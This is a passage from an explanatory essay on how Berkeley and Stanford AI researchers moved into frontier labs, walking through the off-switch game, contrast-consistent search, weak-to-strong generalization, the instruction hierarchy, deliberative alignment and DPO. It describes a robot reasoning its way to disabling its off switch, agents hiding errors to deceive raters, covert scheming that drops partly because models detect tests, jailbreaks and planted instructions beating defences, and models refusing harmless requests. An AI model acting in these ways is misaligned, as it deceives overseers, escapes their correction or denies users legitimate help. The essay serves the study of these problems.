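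Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If the human always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities: the expected gain from good actions, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), and the expected harm from bad ones, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0). Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

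The result depends on the robot learning something from whether the owner presses the button. If the owner decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth 5, half of 10, and the robot would do better to disable the switch, just as it would protect itself from lightning.

### When the robot stops deferring

People make mistakes, and the argument gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the trip is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 28 − 46*e*, which is better than booking at once if *e* is below about 39%.

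If the robot is instead 99% sure that the owner would love the trip, booking at once is worth 39 and waiting is worth 39.6 − 40.2*e*, so the robot defers only if the owner is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time. If it is completely certain, any chance of the owner making a mistake is enough to make it bypass the switch. Bypassing the switch is sometimes right. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

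A fixed error rate is crude, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. The paper instead has the human approve an action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. With β at 20, the owner would refuse the good holiday about 12% of the time but accept the terrible one only about 5% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

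Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human favour waiting. A strong opinion and frequent overruling count against it.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

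As I read the incentives, the more serious limitation is that the button is the robot's only source of information in the game. That limitation would be hard to remove by tuning.

A real assistant could learn about its owner in other ways. The paper concedes that it might disable the switch, read the owner's old travel emails and then decide for itself. The more it learned, the less reason it would have to wait. Waiting also wouldn't help a robot that assigned zero probability to the real harm, because it would attribute every press of the switch to human error.

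Later theorists gave the model a firmer basis in game theory. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the value of the action is random, and the human knows it while the robot knows only the probabilities. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as communication between the human and the robot. It repeats the warning that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the human to be irrational.

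### Shah's change of subject

Shah began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, in which software writes programs from a description of what they should do. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe and aligned AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. He also ran effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington, according to his forum biography. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many were discussing AI risk by then, so he may have encountered the arguments about it there.

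His new subject, like his old one, starts from an incomplete description of what a person wants. In one project he worked on an algorithm that infers people's preferences from the state in which they have left the world. If a robot enters a busy room and finds a fragile vase unbroken in the middle of the floor, people have presumably been walking around it. The robot can conclude that they want the vase intact, although nobody has told it so or shown it how to behave. Shah also started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of other people's research.

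CHAI announced Shah's job at DeepMind together with Fisac's at Princeton and Hadfield-Menell's at MIT. Shah and Hadfield-Menell had the same three advisors, so their training doesn't explain why Shah went to a company and Hadfield-Menell to a university.

Shah now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to a podcast interview that the careers charity 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. He is the first author of the company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Filan, another of CHAI's 15, interviewed co-author Samuel Albanie about it in the AXRP episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). Albanie had been an assistant professor of computer vision, so the team doesn't hire only from places like CHAI.

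The paper focuses on misuse by people and on misaligned models. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train models with "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work too complicated for them to check alone. The second is to use monitoring and access controls in case the training has failed and the model is working against its developers.

This programme is more incremental than CHAI's theory. In the transcript posted as *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah says his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He expects to see problems coming and thinks researchers can already make progress on the main ones by trial and error. Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that successfully aligning today's models is weak evidence about superhuman ones.

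### Dragan's route from robotics

Dragan studied computer science in Bremen and took her PhD in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, where she worked on legible motion. When two bottles stand side by side, the shortest path to the right-hand one at first looks just like a path to the left-hand one. A legible robot swings its arm a little further to the right than necessary, so that a person watching can tell early which bottle it is reaching for.

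At Berkeley, Anca Dragan studied how a robot can work out what a person wants, which led to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and the off-switch game. She helped found the Berkeley AI Research lab (BAIR) and runs a lab for human-robot interaction. She kept her Berkeley professorship when she took over safety at Google DeepMind in 2024. Her new organisation included the team of her former student Rohin Shah, who had already been at the company for about three years.

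### People and methods

CHAI's people are much easier to find at the labs than its methods. RLHF looks closely related to CIRL, since both learn a reward from human behaviour, but they differ in what happens next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward will behave exactly the same if it replaces all its guesses with their average. A chatbot in RLHF is roughly in this position, because it has only the reward model's single score to go by. In the holiday example, the score would be 10, and the chatbot would make the booking.

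A lab can still get a chatbot to ask before booking if its raters prefer answers that ask. The chatbot would then learn to ask, but nothing in the method makes it weigh what it might find out by asking. Whether this matters depends on how well the habit carries over to situations the raters never saw.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF that removes incentives for deception. CIRL belongs to this broader family of games. They acknowledge that researchers had previously tried such games only in simple settings. In their version, an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without having seen the plan. The assistant predicts what the person will do and want, then searches ahead for useful moves. It reduced the number of actions that human players needed. This is progress, but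 placing blocks is still far from answering arbitrary requests in English, where nobody can write down the set of possible preferences.

Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* names five researchers in this area, including Russell and Dragan, but none of the seven former students at the labs. Jenner now works on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Neither line of work requires the model to be uncertain about its goal.

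Some of CHAI's questions have carried over better into later work. Jenner and Emmons supervised an intern's project on CIRL games in which the players don't see everything that happens. Emmons later helped show how RLHF can teach a model to deceive a human evaluator who sees less than the model does. For instance, if a coding agent hides its error messages, a rater who sees only the clean output may score it above an honest agent whose errors are visible. At Berkeley, Carroll studied a related danger, that reinforcement learning may lead a system to manipulate the people whose approval it depends on. He now works on deception at OpenAI.

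## What did Berkeley's robustness and security researchers do at the labs?

Berkeley's robustness research had little to do with assistance games, and mostly different professors worked on it. Jacob Steinhardt has posts in statistics and EECS, Dawn Song and David Wagner come from computer security, and Dan Klein comes from natural language processing. They shared students and wrote papers together, but they have no joint centre with a list of alumni, so one has to trace their students individually. Song and Wagner earned their doctorates at Berkeley, while Steinhardt and Klein earned theirs at Stanford.

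### From altered pictures to chatbots

Hostile inputs became a popular research subject after 2013, when a team that included Ilya Sutskever showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier call a school bus an ostrich. Other researchers proposed dozens of defences, and Nicholas Carlini, a student of Wagner's, became known for showing that many of them didn't work. In 2018 he, Wagner and Anish Athalye of MIT examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and got past six completely and a seventh in part. The defenders had usually tested against existing attacks, but a real attacker would study the defence first. Carlini (2018) wrote his dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, on the subject, with Wagner as chair and Song on the committee.

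Steinhardt, then at Stanford, looked for defences that came with a proof. Let m(x) be a network's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, so that the network is right whenever m(x) is positive. A certified defence guarantees that

min m(x + δ) > 0, over every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε.

Nobody can try every δ, so Steinhardt, Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang calculated a number that the minimum can't fall below. If that number is positive, no attack within the limit will work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They tested the method on handwritten digits, with ε set to a tenth of the range from black to white, and could guarantee that no attack would raise the error rate above 35%. This guarantee was fairly weak, since an ordinary network misreads one or two percent of the same digits when nobody tampers with them.

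Language is harder still, because two prompts can express the same request without sharing a word, so there is no obvious ε. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt, placed robustness beside three other problems: noticing hazards, steering models, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. At the time, Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Carlini was at Google and Schulman was at OpenAI. All except Steinhardt were current or former Berkeley doctoral students.

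In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered two explanations for why safety training fails on chatbots. A chatbot learns several goals at once, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and a prompt can make them conflict. Safety training also covers a much narrower range of text than the model's original training, so the model can interpret some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse. This second explanation is the old robustness problem. They argued that making models bigger wouldn't fix either problem.

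### Steinhardt's own career

Steinhardt wrote his dissertation on robust learning under Liang and finished in 2018, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jacob Steinhardt*. While still a student, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described accidents that ordinary machine learning researchers could study, such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess because it is rewarded for not seeing any. He was one of six authors, along with Dario Amodei, Schulman, Paul Christiano and two others, though LawZero, in *Jacob Steinhardt*, says simply that he wrote it.

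Steinhardt then worked at OpenAI. LawZero calls the job a postdoc, while the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) calls it a research scientist position. The difference doesn't affect the count, because only university postdocs have their own category. He has a Stanford PhD and worked at a frontier lab, but neither biography describes the subject of his work, so he has no confirmed safety role there. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* also lists work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research.

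Steinhardt went from OpenAI to the Berkeley faculty, and in October 2024 he and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a non-profit that builds public tools for inspecting AI systems. He runs it and remains an associate professor, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. In their founding letter, he and Schwettmann describe a tool that would let people search for cases where a model's internal features for deception are active but its output shows no sign of them. One of his recent Berkeley papers, listed for 2026 in ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*, has a similar aim. It presents a way to train language models to answer questions in English about a model's internal values.

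### Where the students went

Carlini joined Google Brain straight after his PhD and stayed for seven years, through its merger with DeepMind. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* why he then left for Anthropic. He thought research on security flaws should be public by default. DeepMind's leadership disagreed, he wrote, and getting papers approved had become much harder. He had also considered starting a non-profit or applying for a faculty job. He chose Anthropic because he could influence models before their release, because he thought he was better at technical work than at advising, and because he could quit after two months without harming anyone else.

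Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic before deciding, but committed to only one year of work on safety and security. He admitted that he had received assurances other applicants might not get. He seems to have stayed on, as Willison, in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*, relays a 2026 report that he and the heads of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Safeguards were to meet the US Commerce Department.

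Dan Hendrycks is probably the best-known alumnus of the group, but he never took a research job at any of the three labs. His 2022 dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, lists Steinhardt as chair of his committee and Song as co-chair, with the philosopher Niko Kolodny among the members. Its abstract first discusses making systems reliable, then making them act in accordance with human values. As a student he was first author of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects whose scores AI companies quoted for years when they released models. He became director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to his biography in *ML Safety*.

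Alexander Wei has safety publications but no safety role. His advisors were Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Steinhardt, and Meta's *Alexander Wei* lists his interests in 2022 as algorithms, economics and machine learning. His dissertation, *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments*, deals with incentives and high-dimensional models. He joined OpenAI's reasoning research, and in July 2025 he announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

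Erik Jones did his PhD under Steinhardt after earning degrees from Stanford, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. The Stanford degrees don't count here because they aren't doctorates. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) lists him only as a researcher at Anthropic. He likely has a safety role, since his 2026 papers in dblp's *Erik Jones* are about whether safeguards hold and testing a model's character.

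Ruiqi Zhong worked at Anthropic while still a student. In about 2024 he described himself as a part-time research scientist there and said his subject was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks where people alone struggle to tell what is true. He co-wrote a study in which ordinary RLHF made a model better at convincing time-limited human judges without making it better at the tasks, and the judges approved wrong answers more often than before.

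Eric Wallace works on making OpenAI's next models safe, robust and private, according to *Eric Wallace (OpenAI)*, the University of Pennsylvania's announcement of a talk in March 2026. His USENIX page, *Eric Wallace*, lists almost the same interests from when he was a student, including how models memorise their training data.

| Former student | Advisors | Doctoral research | Employer | Role | Source |
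|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Wagner | Defences for neural networks | Google Brain, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Safety and security | Carlini |
| Eric Wallace | Klein, Song | Security and privacy of language models | OpenAI | Safety and robustness | University of Pennsylvania |
| Collin Burns | Steinhardt, Klein | What language models know (unfinished) | OpenAI | Superalignment | Byline of the 2023 OpenAI paper |
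| Ruiqi Zhong | Steinhardt, Klein | Scalable oversight | Anthropic, part-time | Scalable oversight | Zhong |
| Erik Jones | Steinhardt | Robustness of language models | Anthropic | Researcher; probably safety | Singapore Conference on AI |
| Alexander Wei | Haghtalab, Jordan, Steinhardt | Learning and incentives | OpenAI | Reasoning, not safety | Wei's 2025 announcement |
| Dan Hendrycks | Steinhardt, Song | Machine learning safety | Center for AI Safety | Director; not at a lab | Hendrycks |

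The table leans towards people with a public profile, so it is not a representative sample of the group. For example, *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists a dissertation on misaligned AI agents that Alexander Pan finished under Steinhardt, but Pan has no confirmed job at any of the three labs and so is not counted. Databases are incomplete too. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only two doctoral students for Steinhardt, Wei and Meena Jagadeesan, and omits Hendrycks.

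### Finding answers without labels

Burns did the group's most discussed alignment work. In the second year of his PhD, he gave an interview, *Collin Burns on Alignment Research and Discovering Latent*, about a paper he had written with Haotian Ye, Klein and Steinhardt. They wanted to find out what a language model internally represents as true, even if it has learned to output something else. Knowing this would be useful if a model repeated common misconceptions or gave its raters the answers they wanted to hear.

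Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs yes-or-no questions but no answers. Take the question of whether Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The researchers write it out twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record the model's internal values for each version, φ⁺ and φ⁻. They subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from φ⁺ and the average of all the "no" versions from φ⁻, and rescale each set, so that the last word alone doesn't give the two away. Then they train a small probe, p(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·φ + b))), which turns the internal values into a probability that the text is true. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for its two outputs, training minimises the sum of

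- a consistency loss, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², because a statement and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1;
- a confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², because one of the two should be false.

If the probe outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. Outputting 0.5 for both would be perfectly consistent, but the confidence loss would rise to 0.25, which discourages the probe from always outputting 0.5. Its final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85.

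Swapping a probe's two outputs leaves its loss unchanged, so the method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. In their evaluation, the researchers used whichever labelling was more accurate.

Although CCS had seen no correct answers, it was right about 71% of the time on average across six models and ten datasets, compared with 67% for asking the model directly. Its accuracy also held up when the researchers put misleading text in front of the questions. The same text lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, by almost ten points when they asked it directly.

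Later tests raised doubts about CCS. Scott Emmons, the CHAI student who went to Google DeepMind, found that a standard statistical technique could replace the two losses and keep about 97% of the accuracy by finding the direction in which the paired texts differed most. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the pairs. Fabien Roger reported in 2023 that even random probes reached about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, and that more than 20 unrelated probes did about as well as the one CCS found. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a CCS probe could have a low loss without being accurate.

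A Google DeepMind team including Rohin Shah explained why in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A probe can track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana". If it outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both losses are zero, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is true. The team then added random words to real questions and found that CCS often picked out the added word. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probe could pick out that opinion.

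I find this objection close to decisive against using the two losses to define knowledge, though it isn't decisive against probes in general. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on labelled answers could still recover much of the truth from the models' middle layers, but CCS was supposed to work without labels.

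### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns left Berkeley for OpenAI's Superalignment team, where he worked on the same difficulty from the other side. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of code that nobody understands, its training has to rely on human judgements that are partly wrong. In 2023 no such model existed to experiment on, so the team let a small model stand in for the human. Burns heads the list of primary contributors to the resulting paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and Jan Leike and Sutskever are also among its authors. The experiment had three steps:

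1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions, mistakes included. This is the teacher.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

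Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copied the teacher exactly would also score 60% and have a PGR of 0. A student that scored 75% would have recovered half the gap, for a PGR of (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, and one that scored 84% would have a PGR of 0.8.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 could do better than the weaker model because it already had most of the relevant knowledge from its original training and needed the labels mainly to identify the task.

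A change to the loss brought the PGR to nearly 80%. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual penalty for disagreeing with a label, the student minimised

(1 − α) CE(student, teacher's label) + α CE(student, student's own best guess).

The second term rewards the student for keeping its own prediction when the teacher's differs. It resembles the confidence loss in CCS and has a similar weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether the student's prediction is correct.

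The results were much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, learning which chatbot answers people prefer. The students' PGR on this task was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. PGR can also be misleading. It is very sensitive when the teacher is close to the ceiling. If the teacher scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, one extra point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. A high PGR can also leave many avoidable errors. In the earlier example, a student with a PGR of 0.8 still has an error rate of 16%, when 10% was possible.

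Burns and his co-authors acknowledged two ways the analogy might fail. Human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's, because the strong model was trained on so much human writing. The strong models' training text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, which wouldn't be true of abilities that no human has.

Theorists soon worked out when a student should surpass its teacher. In 2024, Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved that, for squared error and under strong assumptions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The main assumption is that the student can represent the correct answer, and the theorem doesn't directly cover large language models. Wu, a Berkeley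 doctoral student with a grant from OpenAI's Superalignment programme, wrote *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* with Anant Sahai. In their simplified setting, a student with a very poor teacher either generalises well or guesses at random, depending on the conditions.

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with smaller open models in 2024. The student models usually beat their teachers, but none of the new training methods the team tried reliably improved on the plain version. In 2025, Yaowen Ye, Cassidy Laidlaw and Steinhardt found that a popular form of preference training added nothing to simple imitation when the supervision was unreliable. They got better results by using the same comparisons to replace bad examples in the training data.

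Burns returned to learning without labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which the bibliography *Collin Burns* lists among his papers. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. The method searches for a set of answers with a high value of

α Σ log P(answer i | all the other answers) − number of contradictions,

and then trains the model on them. Each answer should be easy for the model to predict from the others, and no two should conflict. On several tests this matched training on correct answers. It works only for concepts the model already has, as the researchers showed with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which the method had no way to discover.

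### Which instructions to obey

Wallace's best-known work at OpenAI is about a weakness in chatbots that is familiar to security engineers. A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, whether it comes from the company that built the product, the user or a web page. An assistant that reads an email could therefore follow instructions from the sender.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then text from tools and websites. The team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of examples. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, the model learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower one. When the two were compatible, it learned to follow the lower one as well, since a model that ignored all instructions from users would be safer but useless.

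Wallace's team reported that the method improved protection of a developer's confidential instructions by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training examples had not included jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini that July and later included a similar ranking, the "chain of command", in its public rules for model behaviour.

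Getting models to apply the ranking consistently has been harder. In *IHEval* (2025), a test by outside researchers, the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Carlini and researchers from all three labs returned to the question of his dissertation. They examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, and attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

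Wallace also worked on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024 and used for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Earlier safety training showed a model good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules. For deliberative alignment, the researchers gave a model the written safety rules, had it reason about them in response to a prompt, and kept the examples that a second model rated highly. They then trained on these examples with the rules removed from the prompts, so the model had to learn the rules. Next they used reinforcement learning with a judge model that was given the rules but not the reasoning. They withheld the reasoning because rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good might teach it to disguise what it was doing.

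OpenAI reported in a paper that its o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Usually, a model that resists more jailbreaks also refuses more harmless requests. The paper's co-authors included Sam Toyer, from CHAI, and Saachi Jain, who became OpenAI's interim head of safety systems in 2026.

OpenAI and Apollo Research later tried the same approach on scheming, where a model secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In September 2025 they reported that covert actions by the o3 model had fallen from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. Part of the improvement came from the trained model recognising more often that it was being tested, so the 0.4% rate may not hold outside tests.

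Some of Wallace's work at OpenAI has been on safety evaluation. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, he and four colleagues estimated how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm, which matters more for models that anyone can download. The retrained models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, and this helped the company decide to release gpt-oss. Olivia Watkins, the CHAI alumna whose job title at OpenAI doesn't show what she works on, was second author on the resulting paper. That makes it a good deal more likely that she has a safety role, but doesn't establish it.

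## Which Stanford AI doctorates led to alignment and evaluation work?

No single list covers Stanford's AI doctorates. The longest relevant one is Stanford NLP Group's *People*, which gives former members' employers as of around September 2025. It lists three former PhD students at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, but gives a safety team for only one of them, Jesse Mu. Sam Bowman appears only as a professor at New York University, although he had worked at Anthropic for about three years by then. Advisors' lists and their students' biographies fill some of these gaps.

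### Ouyang and InstructGPT

Long Ouyang came to alignment from psychology. He was a graduate student and then a postdoc in Noah Goodman's CoCoLab, according to the lab's alumni list. The lab builds computer models of how people think and use language. With Goodman and two others, he wrote software that finds the experiment that would best distinguish between competing theories.

At OpenAI, Ouyang was the first author of the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes the work as a joint project of the company's Alignment team, so his safety role is clear. CoCoLab does not list a current job for him.

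The project started from a mismatch. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. If someone typed "Write a short story about a bear at the beach", the model might continue with a second writing exercise, because such lines often come in lists. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and retrained the model in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves. GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations.
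2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the pairs.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and PPO adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

Training this way made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French and questions about a passage. The team called the loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. With the reward model *r* and the drift penalty of ordinary RLHF, the model then maximised

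E[ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) ] + γ E[ log π(text) ].

The second average is over GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets how much that text counts.

People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at applying what it had learned to the task, though it had the same architecture and did not contain more knowledge. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

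These results reflect the preferences of a particular group of people. The test prompts came from customers already trying earlier InstructGPT models, and the judges were mostly the contractors who had supplied the training data. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned the first group's particular tastes. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it still made simple mistakes such as accepting a false premise in a question.

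The three-stage outline has changed less than what happens in each stage. Besides the move to automatic checks, models now write some of the demonstrations, as they did for OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

### Preferences without a reward model

The second and third stages were unstable and took a lot of computation. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), a Stanford group merged them by training a chatbot on human comparisons with a single loss and no reinforcement learning. The three equal first authors, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, were PhD students of Chelsea Finn, who had come to Stanford from the Berkeley robot-learning group. Manning was also an author.

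Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under RLHF's drift penalty,

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z(x), so the equation had not been much use in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve it for the reward:

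r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the usual model of human choice, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Let *y*₁ be the answer that a person preferred, *y*₂ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The DPO loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) ) ].

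This is the loss for training a reward model, with the reward replaced by an expression in the chatbot's own probabilities. It depends only on the probabilities that the chatbot and its original version assign to two texts already in the dataset. The chatbot doesn't have to write new answers during training, and no separate reward model is needed to score them.

Suppose β is 0.5. At the start the chatbot is identical to the original, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer four times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the difference between the logarithms is log 8. The implied probability that a person would choose the preferred answer is then 74%, and the loss falls to 0.30.

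The size of each update depends on how wrong the chatbot still is. For a single comparison, the update moves the weights in the direction

β σ(r̂₂ − r̂₁) [ ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ],

where r̂ is the implied reward, β log(π/π₀). The factor σ(r̂₂ − r̂₁) is 0.5 at the start and 0.26 after the change in the example. It approaches 1 when the chatbot strongly favours the wrong answer. When the researchers left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

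Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the shortcut doesn't exclude any rewards that matter. Every reward has an equivalent that fits the formula and differs from the original by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For instance, adding five points to every answer to one question doesn't change which answers people prefer or which policy is best.

They tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of film reviews, summarising posts and answering single questions, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. A four-point lead on small models is modest, but DPO was also much easier to run.

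Direct Preference Optimization spread quickly, and Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with being more stable and much simpler than RLHF. Researchers have produced many variants. Kawin Ethayarajh, another Stanford NLP PhD graduate, led development of one that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, instead of pairs of answers to compare.

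The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. In the example, halving the probability of the preferred answer and cutting the rejected one to a sixteenth would also give log 8 and a loss of 0.30. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton showed in 2024 that this can undo safety training. When they used DPO to teach a Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%.

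DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Finn and others reported in 2024 that DPO models also get worse if training pushes them too far from the original model. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found the same year that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in all their tests, including difficult programming problems. The original DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while the newer reasoning models learn from checks on their own new attempts. Reinforcement learning has therefore regained much of the use it lost to DPO.

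DPO is an alignment method, but its inventors don't have confirmed safety roles. The alumni page of IRIS Lab, Finn's group, lists Mitchell at OpenAI, Sharma at Google DeepMind and Rafailov at Thinking Machines. Of the 14 former PhD students on the page, four are at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and a fifth is at Google. Their listed title is "research scientist", so they count as general researchers unless other evidence shows they work on safety.

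Nathan Hu had a safety job before he started his doctorate, so the doctorate can't explain it. According to his homepage, he worked in Finn's lab as an undergraduate, spent part of a gap year on reward hacking at Anthropic, and then returned to Stanford for a PhD on interpretability.

### From language tests to model evaluations

Bowman's dissertation was about early neural network models for text. Potts, in *Group*, lists him as a 2016 linguistics PhD with Manning as co-chair. As a student, he led work on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" makes "A man is asleep" false but leaves "The man is famous" open.

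He continued this work as a professor at New York University, where his group helped create GLUE (2018), which combined nine language tasks into one score. Models passed its estimate of human performance in just over a year. The group and its partners released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models passed the human score on it in early 2021.

A high score did not always mean that a model understood the sentences. In 2018, a team that included Bowman found that a simple program could classify about 67% of the Stanford pairs correctly without seeing the first sentence, when guessing would get about a third. It could do this because the people who wrote the false sentences had used words like "nobody" and "sleeping" too often. Bowman also argued that critics could make the opposite mistake of understating what models can do, which leaves people unprepared for the risks. *Sam Bowman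 on benchmarking and AI alignment*, an episode of the podcast from Stanford's CS224u course, covers both problems.

Bowman's interest in safety developed at NYU. In the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he wrote that people would probably keep using machine learning in high-stakes settings even if nobody had shown it to be robust, and that this could lead to catastrophic accidents. He thought it worth looking for dangerous failures now because future systems might share components with current ones.

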